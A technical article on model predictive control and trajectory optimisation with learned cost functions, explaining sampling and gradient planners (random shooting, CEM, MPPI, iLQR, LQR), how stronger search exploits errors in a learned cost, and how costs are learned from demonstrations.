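# Planning against learned cost functions with model predictive control and trajectory optimisation

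## What does it mean to plan against a learned cost?

Many controllers for robots, vehicles and chemical plants choose actions by predicting their outcomes. Such a controller contains a dynamics model, a function that predicts the system's next state from its current state and an action. The controller runs candidate sequences of actions through the model, assigns each predicted outcome a number called the cost, and carries out the sequence with the lowest cost, or at least the start of it.

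Traditionally, an engineer writes the cost by hand, for example as the squared distance from a target temperature plus a penalty for fuel use. This works badly for tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula, such as walking with a natural gait. Researchers can instead fit the cost to data, such as people's judgements of which of two video clips shows the better behaviour. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports that robots increasingly plan this way. The planner then minimises a learned cost instead of the true cost, which is the quantity the designer wants to be low. The two costs can agree on everything in the data and disagree elsewhere, and the planner's search for the lowest learned cost is not limited to situations the data covers.

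### The problem the planner solves

Write $s$ for the current state, $x_k$ for the predicted state $k$ steps from now and $u_k$ for the action at that step. The planner looks for the actions that solve

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V(x_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = s, \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k).$$

Here $f$ is the dynamics model, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps the plan looks ahead. The stage cost $\ell$ applies at every step. The terminal cost $V$ applies once, at the last state, and represents the cost of everything that happens afterwards. Most applications add constraints, such as the limits of a valve or a region the robot must avoid. Trajectory optimisation is control engineers' term for the search for the best action sequence. One of its first uses was computing thrust profiles for rockets.

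This planning problem simplifies what the designer wants, which is low cost over the whole future in a random environment. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from that larger problem through two simplifications. They first replace the endless future with $H$ steps and a terminal cost, then replace the random environment with a model that predicts a single next state. Because the model predicts only one outcome for each action, the planner can use a fixed list of actions instead of a rule for every state it might meet.

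Ideally, $V$ equals the cost-to-go, the total cost that will still accrue after the plan ends. Control engineers call an estimate of that total a value function. Reiter and colleagues explain that a short horizon suffices when this estimate is good. With a long horizon the quality of $V$ matters less, and many practitioners set it to zero and accept the extra computing time. But zero can be a wrong estimate. When Bakshi and Bose gave a simulated one-legged hopper its true reward and a 20-step horizon with no terminal term, hard search still made it fall over in most runs, because a fall after the twentieth step does not affect the plan's score.

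Any of the functions in the problem can be learned from data. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, focuses on the terminal cost, which a neural network can learn before the controller runs. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which searches many moves ahead and then uses a learned evaluator to score the positions where it stops. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) puts adjustable parameters in the stage cost, the terminal cost and the dynamics model.

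### Planning again at every step

If a controller follows a plan without updating it, the system's actual state drifts away from the predicted one. Model predictive control (MPC) avoids this by solving the problem above from the current state, applying only the first action, discarding the rest of the plan, measuring the resulting state, and solving the problem again from there.

Model predictive control was developed in refineries and power plants. The idea had already appeared in a 1963 paper by Propoi and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, but Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, credit industry with making it work on operating units. Shell first applied its own version in 1973. The method was attractive because it could raise profits. A plant's most profitable operating point often lies where several limits meet, and a controller that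 predicts violations can run closer to those limits. One early installation, on a refinery distillation column, reportedly brought in 150,000 dollars a year. Qin and Badgwell's survey of vendors, in a table reproduced in Rawlings's *MPC*, counted 4,542 applications, 1,985 of them in refining. The pioneering systems took their dynamics models from plant tests, while the cost was a plain quadratic penalty chosen by an engineer, so the main concern was whether the model was accurate.

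Replanning helps keep prediction errors from accumulating. Suppose the model predicts that a push will move a cart 1 metre, but the cart moves only 0.8. The next plan starts from the measured 0.8, so the missing 0.2 does not carry forward into every later prediction. *On the accuracy of the model predictive control method* (Angelov, Domínguez Corella and Veliov, 2025) proves a version of this for tasks of fixed length, where each new plan runs from the present to the end of the task. The theorem allows for three errors at each step: a wrong measurement, a wrong forecast of the system's parameters, and an optimiser that stops short of the optimum. The gap between the resulting control and the ideal one depends on the average of these errors over the steps, so an occasional large error does little harm. For some classes of problem the gap grows in proportion to that average, and for others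 with its square root, which is worse when errors are small.

The theorem requires that the errors at each step stay below some threshold and that the problem be well behaved near its ideal solution. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for quadratic stage costs. Where the controller stabilises the system, stability counteracts the build-up of model error, and the resulting bounds hold for every horizon length.

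None of this extends to a cost that is badly wrong. In the setting of Angelov and colleagues, a bad forecast can distort the cost accumulated along the way, but only within the threshold, and the terminal cost is exact. Replanning doesn't correct a wrong cost, because a new measurement improves the controller's estimate of the system's state but contains no information about how the designer would judge that state.

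### Three things that can be wrong

Faulwasser, Lucia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Teaching MPC* that a plan is optimal only for the mathematical problem as written. A planner with a learned cost can depart from the designer's wishes in three ways. The dynamics model may predict the wrong states. The learned cost may give correctly predicted states the wrong score. The search may also miss the minimum, as it normally does when a problem has many actions and several local minima.

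A little algebra shows how these combine. Let $C(a)$ be the true cost of executing plan $a$, and $\hat{C}(a)$ the score the planner computes for it. Define the error on that plan as

$$e(a) = \hat{C}(a) - C(a).$$

Bakshi and Bose use the same definition for returns, where high is good; with costs the sign flips, and the dangerous errors are the negative ones, which make a plan look cheaper than it is. Now let $a^\ast$ be the truly best plan and $\hat{a}$ the one the planner picks. Then

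$$C(\hat{a}) - C(a^\ast) = \big[\hat{C}(\hat{a}) - \hat{C}(a^\ast)\big] + e(a^\ast) - e(\hat{a}).$$

The left side is the true loss from planning. The bracket on the right depends on how good the search is. A perfect search makes it zero or negative, because no plan scores lower than the one it picks, while a poor search can leave it positive. The last term, $-e(\hat{a})$, is the plan's optimism, the amount by which the prediction was better than the outcome. A stronger search shrinks the bracket, but it also tends to increase the last term by selecting plans with large negative errors, which lower the score. Selecting plans for their errors is called exploitation.

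The error $e$ combines the model's mistakes with the cost's. Bakshi and Bose separate them by experiment. Their planner rolls out its candidates on the same simulator in which the robot then acts, so the predicted states are correct. They run the same search once with the learned reward and once with the true one, and attribute the difference to the learned reward. This comparison isn't possible on a physical robot. The separation is also not always meaningful. When training tunes the model and the cost together to get the total right, as in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, a mistake in one can cancel a mistake in the other on the training data but not elsewhere.

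Only differences in $e$ between plans affect the planner's output. If the learned cost overstates every candidate by the same amount $b$, then $\hat{C}(a) - \hat{C}(a') = C(a) - C(a')$ for any two candidates, so the planner makes the same choice as it would with the true cost. The same holds for planners that average their candidates using weights proportional to $\exp(-\hat{C}/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a positive parameter. The offset multiplies every weight by $\exp(-b/\lambda)$, which cancels when the planner scales the weights to sum to one. Bakshi and Bose therefore measure the spread of the error across the candidates at a given state and ignore its average.

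The candidates must be of equal length for this to work. Adding a positive constant $b$ to the cost of each step adds $Hb$ to every plan of $H$ steps, which doesn't change their ranking. But if some plans end early because the robot falls or finishes, the same constant favours shorter plans. Comparisons between clips also determine a learned reward only up to its scale and zero point, so the true reward must be converted to the learned reward's units before one is subtracted from the other.

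### A point on a line

Later sections return to the following small example. A point starts at $x = 0$ and moves by at most 1 in either direction at each step. There are no stage costs. The true terminal cost is $(x-1)^2$, so the goal is $x = 1$. The model is exact, so the point goes where the plan sends it.

The training data cover every position up to $x = 2$, and there the learned cost equals the true cost. Beyond $x = 2$, no data constrain the learned cost. Suppose it equals $2|x-3| - 1$ there, which falls from 1 at $x = 2$ to a false minimum of $-1$ at $x = 3$ and then rises. The true cost at $x = 3$ is 4, so the error there is $-5$. A test on held-out data from the same range as the training data would show no error.

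A planner with a one-step horizon can reach any point between $-1$ and 1. It picks $x = 1$, where the learned and true costs are both 0. When it replans, it stays there, because it can now get no farther than $x = 2$, where the learned cost is 1. A planner with a three-step horizon can reach $x = 3$, and it goes there because the learned cost is $-1$, lower than the 0 at $x = 1$. In the equation above, the bracket is $-1$, $e(a^\ast)$ is 0 and $-e(\hat{a})$ is 5, which gives the true loss of 4. Adding 10 to the learned cost everywhere would make the fit look terrible but would not change either planner's choice.

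The three-step planner fails only if its search finds the false minimum. If the search starts from the plan "stay put" and improves it by small downhill adjustments, it will stop at $x = 1$, because the learned cost rises between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. This search misses the plan with the lowest learned cost but produces the best possible result.

Random search shows the same effect, which grows with the number of samples. The planner draws $N$ plans, with each move uniform between $-1$ and 1, and keeps the one with the lowest learned cost. Only end points between 2.5 and 3.5 have a learned cost below zero, so the planner ends up there exactly when at least one of its samples does. A single three-step sample has a 1 in 384 chance of ending there. The table gives the chance that the planner picks such a plan, whose true cost is always above 2.25.

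| Horizon | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 steps | 2.6% | 23% | 93% |
| 4 steps | 12% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 5 steps | 21% | 91% | over 99.9% |

In every row except the first, more samples help the search find plans with a lower learned cost, but the result gets worse. Down each column, lengthening the horizon first makes the false minimum reachable, then gives random plans more ways to reach it.

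This seems to contradict the usual advice that looking further ahead makes a controller less dependent on its terminal cost. Bertsekas suggests that long lookahead probably helped AlphaZero and similar chess programs more than their learned evaluators did. The advice assumes that the steps of a plan are scored correctly and only its end is scored by a guess, so each additional step replaces some guesswork with fact. In chess, the rules supply those facts. The point on the line has no stage costs, so a longer plan adds no facts and only widens the set of places where the guess applies. A robot with a learned stage cost falls between these two cases, and can be nearly as badly off as the point.

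Replanning does not help the three-step planner either. Suppose the task lasts three steps and the planner replans after each one. It first plans to move by 1 three times. After the first move, the point is at $x = 1$, where the true cost is zero, and the measurement is correct. But the planner can still reach $x = 3$ in the two remaining moves, so it plans to keep going.

With a fixed two-step horizon, replanning causes the failure. From $x = 0$ the planner can get no further than $x = 2$, so it plans to finish at the goal, and it would succeed if it executed that whole plan. But if it moves early rather than late, it arrives at $x = 1$ after one step and plans two steps ahead again. The new plan can reach the false minimum, which was out of range from $x = 0$ but is exactly two steps from $x = 1$.

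## How does a planner search for a low-cost plan?

As the point on a line showed, where a planner ends up depends on its search as well as on its cost.

A plan of $H$ steps with $m$ numbers per action is a list of $n = Hm$ numbers, and the planner needs a list with a low cost. Some algorithms draw many lists at random and compare their costs. Others start from one list and use the gradient of the cost to improve it.

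### Random shooting

Random shooting, the random search in the previous section's table, draws $N$ plans from a fixed distribution and keeps the one with the lowest cost. It needs only a score for each plan, so the cost function may have jumps or flat stretches, and the model may be a simulator that can't be differentiated.

*An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this method pure random search. Under mild conditions it eventually finds the global minimum, but the number of evaluations it needs grows exponentially with $n$. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead for an arm with seven joints has to choose 140 numbers. Even if a good plan only required each number to fall in the right half of its range, just one sample in about $10^{42}$ would qualify.

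Predictive sampling, a simple variant common in robotics, searches near the current plan instead. It makes several noisy copies of that plan and keeps the best of the copies and the original, so the predicted cost never rises from one round to the next. Planners also reduce $n$ by choosing a few points and drawing a smooth curve through them, rather than choosing every action separately.

### The cross-entropy method

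The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses the good samples to decide where to sample next. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw $N$ plans from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
2. Run each plan through the dynamics model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the $M$ cheapest plans, known as the elites.
4. Refit the distribution to the elites and return to step 1.

The refit in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) is the usual one, with both sums running over the elites:

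$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{M}\sum a, \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \frac{1}{M}\sum (a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top.$$

After a set number of rounds, the planner takes the final mean as its plan.

If the point starts at $x=0$ and the horizon is one step, a plan is a single move, which equals the end position. Suppose the planner samples the moves $-0.8$, $-0.2$, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Their costs, $(x-1)^2$, are 3.24, 1.44, 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0. With three elites, CEM keeps the lowest-cost moves, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The mean rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the standard deviation falls from 0.59 to 0.24. The next round therefore samples mostly between the middle of the range and the goal.

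CEM was developed in the 1990s to estimate the probability of rare events. In planning, the rare event is a plan whose cost falls below some threshold. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) explains that the name comes from the refit, which picks the distribution closest to that of the low-cost plans and so minimises the cross-entropy between the two.

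The method uses a lot of computation. The planner in *LeWorldModel* (2026), which searches in a dynamics model learned from images, draws 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, so producing one plan takes 9,000 simulated runs. In *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) tried to make CEM fast enough to run on a robot. Their most interesting change is to the noise. When a planner draws each action independently, the actions largely cancel out. On the line, 30 moves could carry the point 30 units, but 30 independent random moves typically leave it about 3 units from its start.

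Pinneri and colleagues sample plans using noise that changes slowly from step to step, so the plans travel further. In the extreme case, where every move in a plan is the same, a random three-step plan has a 1 in 12 chance of ending between 2.5 and 3, compared with 1 in 384 when each move is drawn independently. Such noise helps a robot hand reach a distant object, but it also makes a planner more likely to reach distant states where a learned cost is wrong.

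"Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning" introduces iCEM, a version of the cross-entropy method (CEM) that carries some of the lowest-cost plans, called elites, over to the next round. iCEM executes the first action of the best plan it has scored, whereas standard CEM executes the first action of a mean plan that it never scored. The paper reports that iCEM needs 2.7 to 22 times fewer samples on difficult simulated tasks.

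CEM can still settle in a local minimum, a plan that is better than similar plans but worse than some very different one. Once the elites lie close together, $\Sigma$ is small and later rounds barely explore. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, kept $\Sigma$ fixed when they ran CEM on a small self-driving car, because a good plan can become disastrous within a few steps and a narrow distribution cannot adapt to the change. Large action spaces also remain difficult, as *LeWorldModel* acknowledges.

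### Model predictive path integral control

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all of its samples, with more weight on the cheaper ones. It draws plans $a_1,\dots,a_N$ around the current plan and computes

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\hat{C}(a_i)/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(-\hat{C}(a_j)/\lambda)}, \qquad \bar{a} = \sum_i w_i a_i.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the temperature. With the same six samples as before and a temperature of 0.5, the sample at 1.0 gets 39% of the weight, the one at 0.7 gets 32% and the one at 0.4 gets 19%, and the weighted average is 0.69. At 0.05, the two best samples get nearly all the weight, 86% and 14%, and the average is 0.96. At a very high temperature, every sample gets equal weight and the average stays at 0.2.

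*Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) tested a range of temperatures and found that very low values made the update erratic, because it depended on one or a few samples, and very high values let poor plans dilute the good ones. The temperatures that worked also differed between tasks, from 4 on a block-pushing task to 128 on a navigation task.

Such differences arise partly because temperature has the same units as the cost. Multiplying the cost by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10, and would move the average in the example from 0.69 to 0.96. Preference data do not determine the scale of a learned cost, so a temperature means little until someone fixes that scale. Bakshi and Bose fix it by standardising their learned reward.

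CEM avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking of the plans. It therefore gives the worst elite plan the same weight as the best, however much their costs differ. Williams and colleagues consider this a disadvantage, but it is less clearly one when the cost is learned, because an exceptionally low cost may be an error, and MPPI at a low temperature would give that plan almost all the weight.

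#### Why the weights are exponential

The formula for the weights comes from a trade-off between finding a low cost and staying close to the proposals, meaning the plans as the planner first drew them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let $q$ give each of the $N$ samples the weight $1/N$, and look for the weights $p$ that minimise

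$$\sum_i p_i\,\hat{C}(a_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Write $Z = \sum_j q_j \exp(-\hat{C}(a_j)/\lambda)$ and $w_i = q_i\exp(-\hat{C}(a_i)/\lambda)/Z$. Because every $q_i$ is the same, these are the MPPI weights. Taking the logarithm of $w_i$ and rearranging gives $\hat{C}(a_i) = -\lambda\log(w_i/q_i) - \lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,w) - \lambda\log Z.$$

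The last term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $p = w$, so the MPPI weights minimise the objective exactly. The higher the temperature, the more heavily the objective penalises departures from the proposals. Bakshi and Bose point out that developers of language models use the same objective when they train a model on human feedback and penalise it for drifting from the original.

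This explains the weights but not why MPPI executes an average. Williams and colleagues reach the average through another KL divergence. They look for the Gaussian that lies closest to the weighted distribution, with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$ and a mean plan $U$ that they can choose. Only one term of that divergence depends on $U$:

$$\tfrac12\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-U)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a_i-U).$$

It is smallest at the weighted average, $U=\sum_i w_i a_i$.

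An average of good plans can be a bad plan. For example, half of a car's best sampled plans might pass a tree on the left and half on the right, and their average would hit the tree. On the line, averaging a plan that ends at 1 with a plan that ends at 3 gives a plan that ends at 2, where the learned cost is higher than at 1 or 3. Bakshi and Bose measured how much true return their robots lost by executing the average instead of a plan sampled according to the weights. The loss was at most 0.05 standard deviations on every task except opening a window, where it was 0.15. Their planner draws its samples close to a single plan, which probably makes splits like the one around the tree rare.

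MPPI suits parallel hardware because its samples are independent. Williams and colleagues used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track, running the computation on an onboard graphics processor. Simulating 1,200 plans of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the dynamics model every second. Because MPPI doesn't need gradients, their cost function could include a sudden penalty for hitting a barrier.

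### Following the slope

Jordana and colleagues show that an MPPI update is approximately a downhill step on a blurred version of the cost. In their example, the cost has one deep, narrow minimum and one shallow, wide minimum. Blurring by a plain average makes the two about equally deep, whereas MPPI's blur widens the deep one until it nearly absorbs the shallow one. This is useful when the deep minimum is real, but in a learned cost that minimum may be an error.

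They also note that with very large samples, the update becomes almost deterministic and the search loses the randomness that can move it out of a local minimum.

A planner can compute the slope directly if its dynamics model and cost are differentiable, so that small changes in the input have a computable effect on the output. Neural networks generally meet this condition. The planner rolls the plan forward, stores the states and then works backwards. Write $g_k$ for the derivative of the remaining cost with respect to the state $x_k$. Then

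$$g_H = \nabla V(x_H), \qquad g_k = \nabla_x \ell(x_k,u_k) + f_x^\top g_{k+1},$$

and the slope with respect to the action $u_k$ is $\nabla_u \ell(x_k,u_k) + f_u^\top g_{k+1}$. The matrices $f_x$ and $f_u$ contain the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state and action. The planner moves each action a little way against its slope and repeats the whole procedure. This is backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, applied to actions instead of network weights. A single backward pass gives the slope for all $n$ numbers, so large action spaces are less of an obstacle than they are for sampling.

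For a one-step plan at $x=0$, the slope of the cost is $-2$. With a step size of 0.25, the plan moves to 0.5, then 0.75, and so on towards the goal.

Longer plans are more sensitive to the step size. In a three-step plan of zeros, the slope of the cost with respect to each action is $-2$. A step size of 0.4 raises each action by 0.8, so the plan now ends at 2.4, past the hump at $x=2$. The next gradient step takes it to the false minimum at $x=3$. Checking that the cost fell would not have prevented the jump, because the jump lowers the learned cost from 1 to 0.2.

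The slope for an early action also passes through one factor of $f_x$ for every later step. If each factor shrinks the slope by 10%, only 0.5% remains after 50 steps, and the planner has almost no information about how to change its first actions. If each factor enlarges it by 10%, the slope grows 117-fold and the updates become erratic. Contact between objects causes a different problem. While a gripper is not touching a block, a slight change in the gripper's path does not move the block, so a cost on the block's position has zero slope.

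*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) lists local minima and instability from differentiating through the whole rollout as the main obstacles to gradient planning in learned models. Its planner treats the predicted states as additional unknowns and adjusts them in parallel, which avoids one long chain of derivatives. It also blocks gradients through the model's state input and keeps those for the actions, which worked better.

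Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, alternate CEM rounds with gradient steps. They use sampling to escape local minima and gradients to handle many actions. They report that this converges faster than CEM, with results at least as good.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

Gradient descent requires a choice of step size, but for one class of problems the planner can compute the exact answer in a single backward pass. In these problems, the dynamics are linear, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, the stage cost is $\frac12(x^\top W x + u^\top R u)$ and the terminal cost is $\frac12 x^\top W_H x$. The solution is called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR).

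It relies on the fact that the lowest achievable remaining cost at every step is also quadratic in the state, $\frac12 x^\top P_k x$. At the end of the plan, $P_H = W_H$. One step earlier, the planner minimises

$$\tfrac12 x^\top W x + \tfrac12 u^\top R u + \tfrac12 (Ax+Bu)^\top P_{k+1}(Ax+Bu)$$

over $u$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best action as a matrix times the state:

$$u_k = K_k x_k, \qquad K_k = -(R + B^\top P_{k+1}B)^{-1}B^\top P_{k+1}A.$$

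Putting that action back into the expression gives the matrix for the step before, a formula known as the Riccati equation:

$$P_k = W + A^\top P_{k+1}A + A^\top P_{k+1}B\,K_k.$$

The planner repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the first. The amount of computation grows in proportion to $H$, and the result is a rule for acting from any state, not only the states on the plan.

Suppose the point has three steps, each move costs $u^2$, and the true terminal cost applies at the end. Let the state be the distance from the goal, so that $A=B=1$, $W=0$, $R=2$ and $P_3=2$. The backward pass gives gains of $-\frac12$ for the last move, $-\frac13$ for the one before and $-\frac14$ for the first. Starting one unit away, the point covers a quarter of the distance, then a third of what remains, then half of what remains, so each move is 0.25. It stops at $x=0.75$ because going all the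 way would increase the movement cost by more than it would reduce the terminal cost.

### Repeating the pass on local approximations

Robots are rarely linear and learned costs are rarely quadratic, but close to any given plan both often look roughly that way. Iterative LQR (iLQR) and the older differential dynamic programming (DDP) use this to improve a plan in repeated passes. Stachowicz and Theodorou (2021), in *Optimal-Horizon Model-Predictive Control with Differential Dynamic Programming*, describe the standard procedure:

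1. Run the current actions $\bar{u}_k$ through the model to get the states $\bar{x}_k$.
2. Around that trajectory, approximate the dynamics and the remaining cost by their derivatives.
3. Work backwards to find a correction $d_k$ and a gain $K_k$ for each step.
4. Run the model forward with $u_k = \bar{u}_k + \alpha d_k + K_k(x_k-\bar{x}_k)$. If the total cost has not fallen, reduce $\alpha$ and try again.

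For the backward pass, write $V'$ for the approximate remaining cost at the next step. Subscripts denote derivatives:

$$Q_u = \ell_u + f_u^\top V'_x,\quad Q_{uu} = \ell_{uu} + f_u^\top V'_{xx}f_u,\quad Q_{ux} = \ell_{ux} + f_u^\top V'_{xx}f_x.$$

Then $d_k = -Q_{uu}^{-1}Q_u$ and $K_k = -Q_{uu}^{-1}Q_{ux}$. These are the formulas for iLQR. DDP adds the second derivatives of the dynamics to $Q_{uu}$ and $Q_{ux}$. Many implementations leave out these derivatives because they are large arrays and don't affect the solution once the method has converged.

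With good curvature information, these methods need few passes. For the one-step point at $x=0$, $Q_u=-2$ and $Q_{uu}=2$, so the correction is exactly 1 and one pass reaches the goal. But beyond $x=2$ the learned cost is made of straight lines, so $Q_{uu}$ is zero and the correction, which divides by it, cannot be computed. Solvers usually add a positive number to $Q_{uu}$, which here turns the update into an ordinary gradient step. Many neural networks have the same problem because they are built from rectified linear units, which make them piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. An effort penalty in the stage cost helps by adding some curvature.

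Both methods find local minima, and their approximations hold only near the current trajectory. The methods can also exploit errors unrelated to learning. Some planners choose both the actions and the length of the time step, in order to finish a task quickly. Stachowicz and Theodorou warn that such a planner can lengthen the step until the robot crosses an obstacle between one predicted state and the next.

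### Adding constraints

The LQR formulas don't include limits on the actions or forbidden regions. Designers can add penalties for violating them, but sequential convex programming includes both as constraints in the optimisation problem. A minimisation problem is convex when its cost function is bowl-shaped and the set of allowed solutions has no dents or holes. Every local minimum is then a global one, and reliable solvers exist for such problems.

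The planner starts from a current plan and replaces the dynamics and any nonlinear constraints with linear approximations, and the cost with a convex one. It adds a trust region, which limits how far the new plan may move from the old one. After solving this simpler problem, it compares the predicted improvement with the improvement under the full model and cost. If the two agree, it accepts the new plan and may enlarge the trust region. If not, it shrinks the region and solves again.

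The method needs derivatives and a reasonable starting plan, and it can still end in a local minimum. The approximate problem may also have no solution, in which case planners usually allow constraint violations but add a large penalty for them. In the point example, a trust region of 0.1 per action would let the end of a three-step plan move by at most 0.3 in each round, and the plan would settle at the goal instead of jumping over the hump. That would be lucky, though, because the test only compares the approximation with the learned cost and doesn't check the learned cost against the true cost.

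### What counts as a harder search

Search strength is how far a planner moves from its proposals towards the plans with the best scores. For the methods that draw samples, the KL divergence provides a common scale. Here it is for one update on the six samples:

| Method | New plan | KL divergence from the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20 | 0 |
| MPPI, temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
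| CEM, three elites | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| MPPI, temperature 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.38 |
| Random shooting | 1.00 | 1.79 |

CEM with $M$ elites always scores $\log(N/M)$. Random shooting keeps a single plan and scores $\log N$, the maximum for any weighting of $N$ samples. Lowering the temperature moves MPPI's score towards this maximum, and drawing more samples raises the maximum. Bakshi and Bose use 256 samples, which gives a maximum of 5.5, and vary the temperature from 3 (which they call "gentle") to 0.01 ("hard").

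The maximum applies to a single update. A planner that draws new samples around its improved plan can move much further, so the number of rounds also matters. The learning rate, which is the fraction of the way that MPPI moves from the old plan to the weighted average, matters too. In the experiments of Jordana and colleagues, moving a tenth of the way worked better than moving all the way for a walking robot, but worse for a humanoid standing up.

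Gradient planners have no set of samples to reweight. They search harder when they take more steps, start from more points, or take larger steps, up to the size at which the steps become unstable. The distance a plan moves still allows a rough comparison with sampling planners. Williams and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance is half the squared distance between their means, measured in units of the noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, moving a plan from 0 to 1 gives a divergence of 2. A gradient planner has no limit like $\log N$ on this distance. It stops when the gradient reaches zero, when it hits a constraint or when time runs out.

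### Warm starts and learned policies

A controller that replans many times a second usually gives each search a warm start. It takes the previous plan, drops the action it has just executed, adds a guess at the end and searches from there. Williams and colleagues do this for MPPI, Pinneri and colleagues for CEM, and Stachowicz and Theodorou for DDP. However, the version of iCEM in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) does not shift the plan between replanning steps, though it keeps its five best plans from one round to the next.

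Warm starts let a few rounds of search per step add up to a thorough search, but they also preserve mistakes. Suppose the planner has a fixed three-step horizon and has found the plan that takes the point to the false minimum at $x=3$. After one move, the point is at $x=1$, the goal. The shifted plan, two more moves of 1 and then a pause, still ends at the false minimum, so any planner that keeps it as a candidate will continue toward $x=3$. A planner that started afresh with 10 random samples would miss the false minimum about half the time, and the point would then stay closer to the goal.

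A sudden disturbance can also make the previous plan useless. If the car skids, every sample around that plan may lead off the track. Williams and colleagues therefore draw a few of their samples (less than 1%) around zero action to help the controller recover.

Proposals can also come from a learned policy, a function that maps each state directly to an action. Bakshi and Bose train a policy to copy the behaviour in their data, run it forward for 20 steps in the simulator, and add noise to the resulting plan to get 256 samples. For their robot arm, ten scripted demonstrations were enough to train the policy. Searching around the policy's plan can improve considerably on the policy when the reward is right. Planning with the true reward raised the return from 412 to 980 on a simulated two-legged runner, and from 898 to 1,090 on opening a drawer.

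With policy proposals, the KL term in MPPI penalises departures from behaviour that resembles the training data, where a learned cost is most likely to be accurate. Wider noise weakens this protection. Suppose a policy proposes plans for the point that end at $x=1$ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About one sample in 740 then ends beyond 2.5, where the learned cost is lower than at the goal, and a set of 256 samples has a 29% chance of containing at least one such sample. Halving the standard deviation cuts the chance for each sample to about one in a billion, but also makes it harder for the search to find plans much better than the policy's own.

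## How are costs learned from demonstrations, preferences and experience?

Staying close to a policy's proposals protects a planner only as far as the learned cost is accurate there, and that depends on the data behind the cost. Engineers fit costs to demonstrations of a task or to people's choices between pairs of trajectories. They fit terminal costs to the system's own experience of what followed each state. (Some planners that work from camera images skip this step and use the distance to a picture of the goal.)

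### Demonstrations

Inverse optimal control, which machine-learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, reverses the planning problem by looking for a cost that makes an expert's behaviour optimal. A cost of zero everywhere meets this requirement but is useless, because it makes every trajectory optimal.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by assuming that the expert chooses at random but favours cheaper trajectories. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be a list of numbers that describe a trajectory $\tau$, called its features, such as the fuel it uses and its final distance from the goal. The learned cost is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$. For a system without randomness, the model gives each trajectory the probability

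$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-\theta^\top\phi(\tau))}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(-\theta^\top\phi(\tau')).$$

These are the MPPI weights at a temperature of 1, with every possible trajectory in place of the samples. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the $M$ demonstrations most probable, so it minimises their negative log-likelihood:

$$J(\theta) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta^\top\phi(\tau_i) + \log Z_\theta.$$

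The derivative of $\log Z_\theta$ is minus the average of the features under $p_\theta$, which gives

$$\nabla J = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi(\tau_i) \;-\; \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\phi(\tau).$$

The gradient is the expert's average features minus the planner's. If the planner uses more fuel than the expert, gradient descent increases the weight on fuel in the cost function, and it stops when the averages match.

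Suppose the point on the line can end its one-step plan at $-1$, 0 or 1, and the only feature is the squared distance from the goal at 1, which is 4, 1 or 0 respectively. An expert ends at 1 three times and at 0 once, so the expert's average feature value is 0.25. With $\theta=0$ all three plans are equally likely and the planner's average is 1.67. The gradient is the expert's average minus the planner's, or $-1.42$, so a descent step of size 0.5 raises $\theta$ to 0.71 and lowers the planner's average to 0.47. The averages match at $\theta \approx 1.22$. If the expert had always reached the goal, no finite weight would match the averages and $\theta$ would grow without limit.

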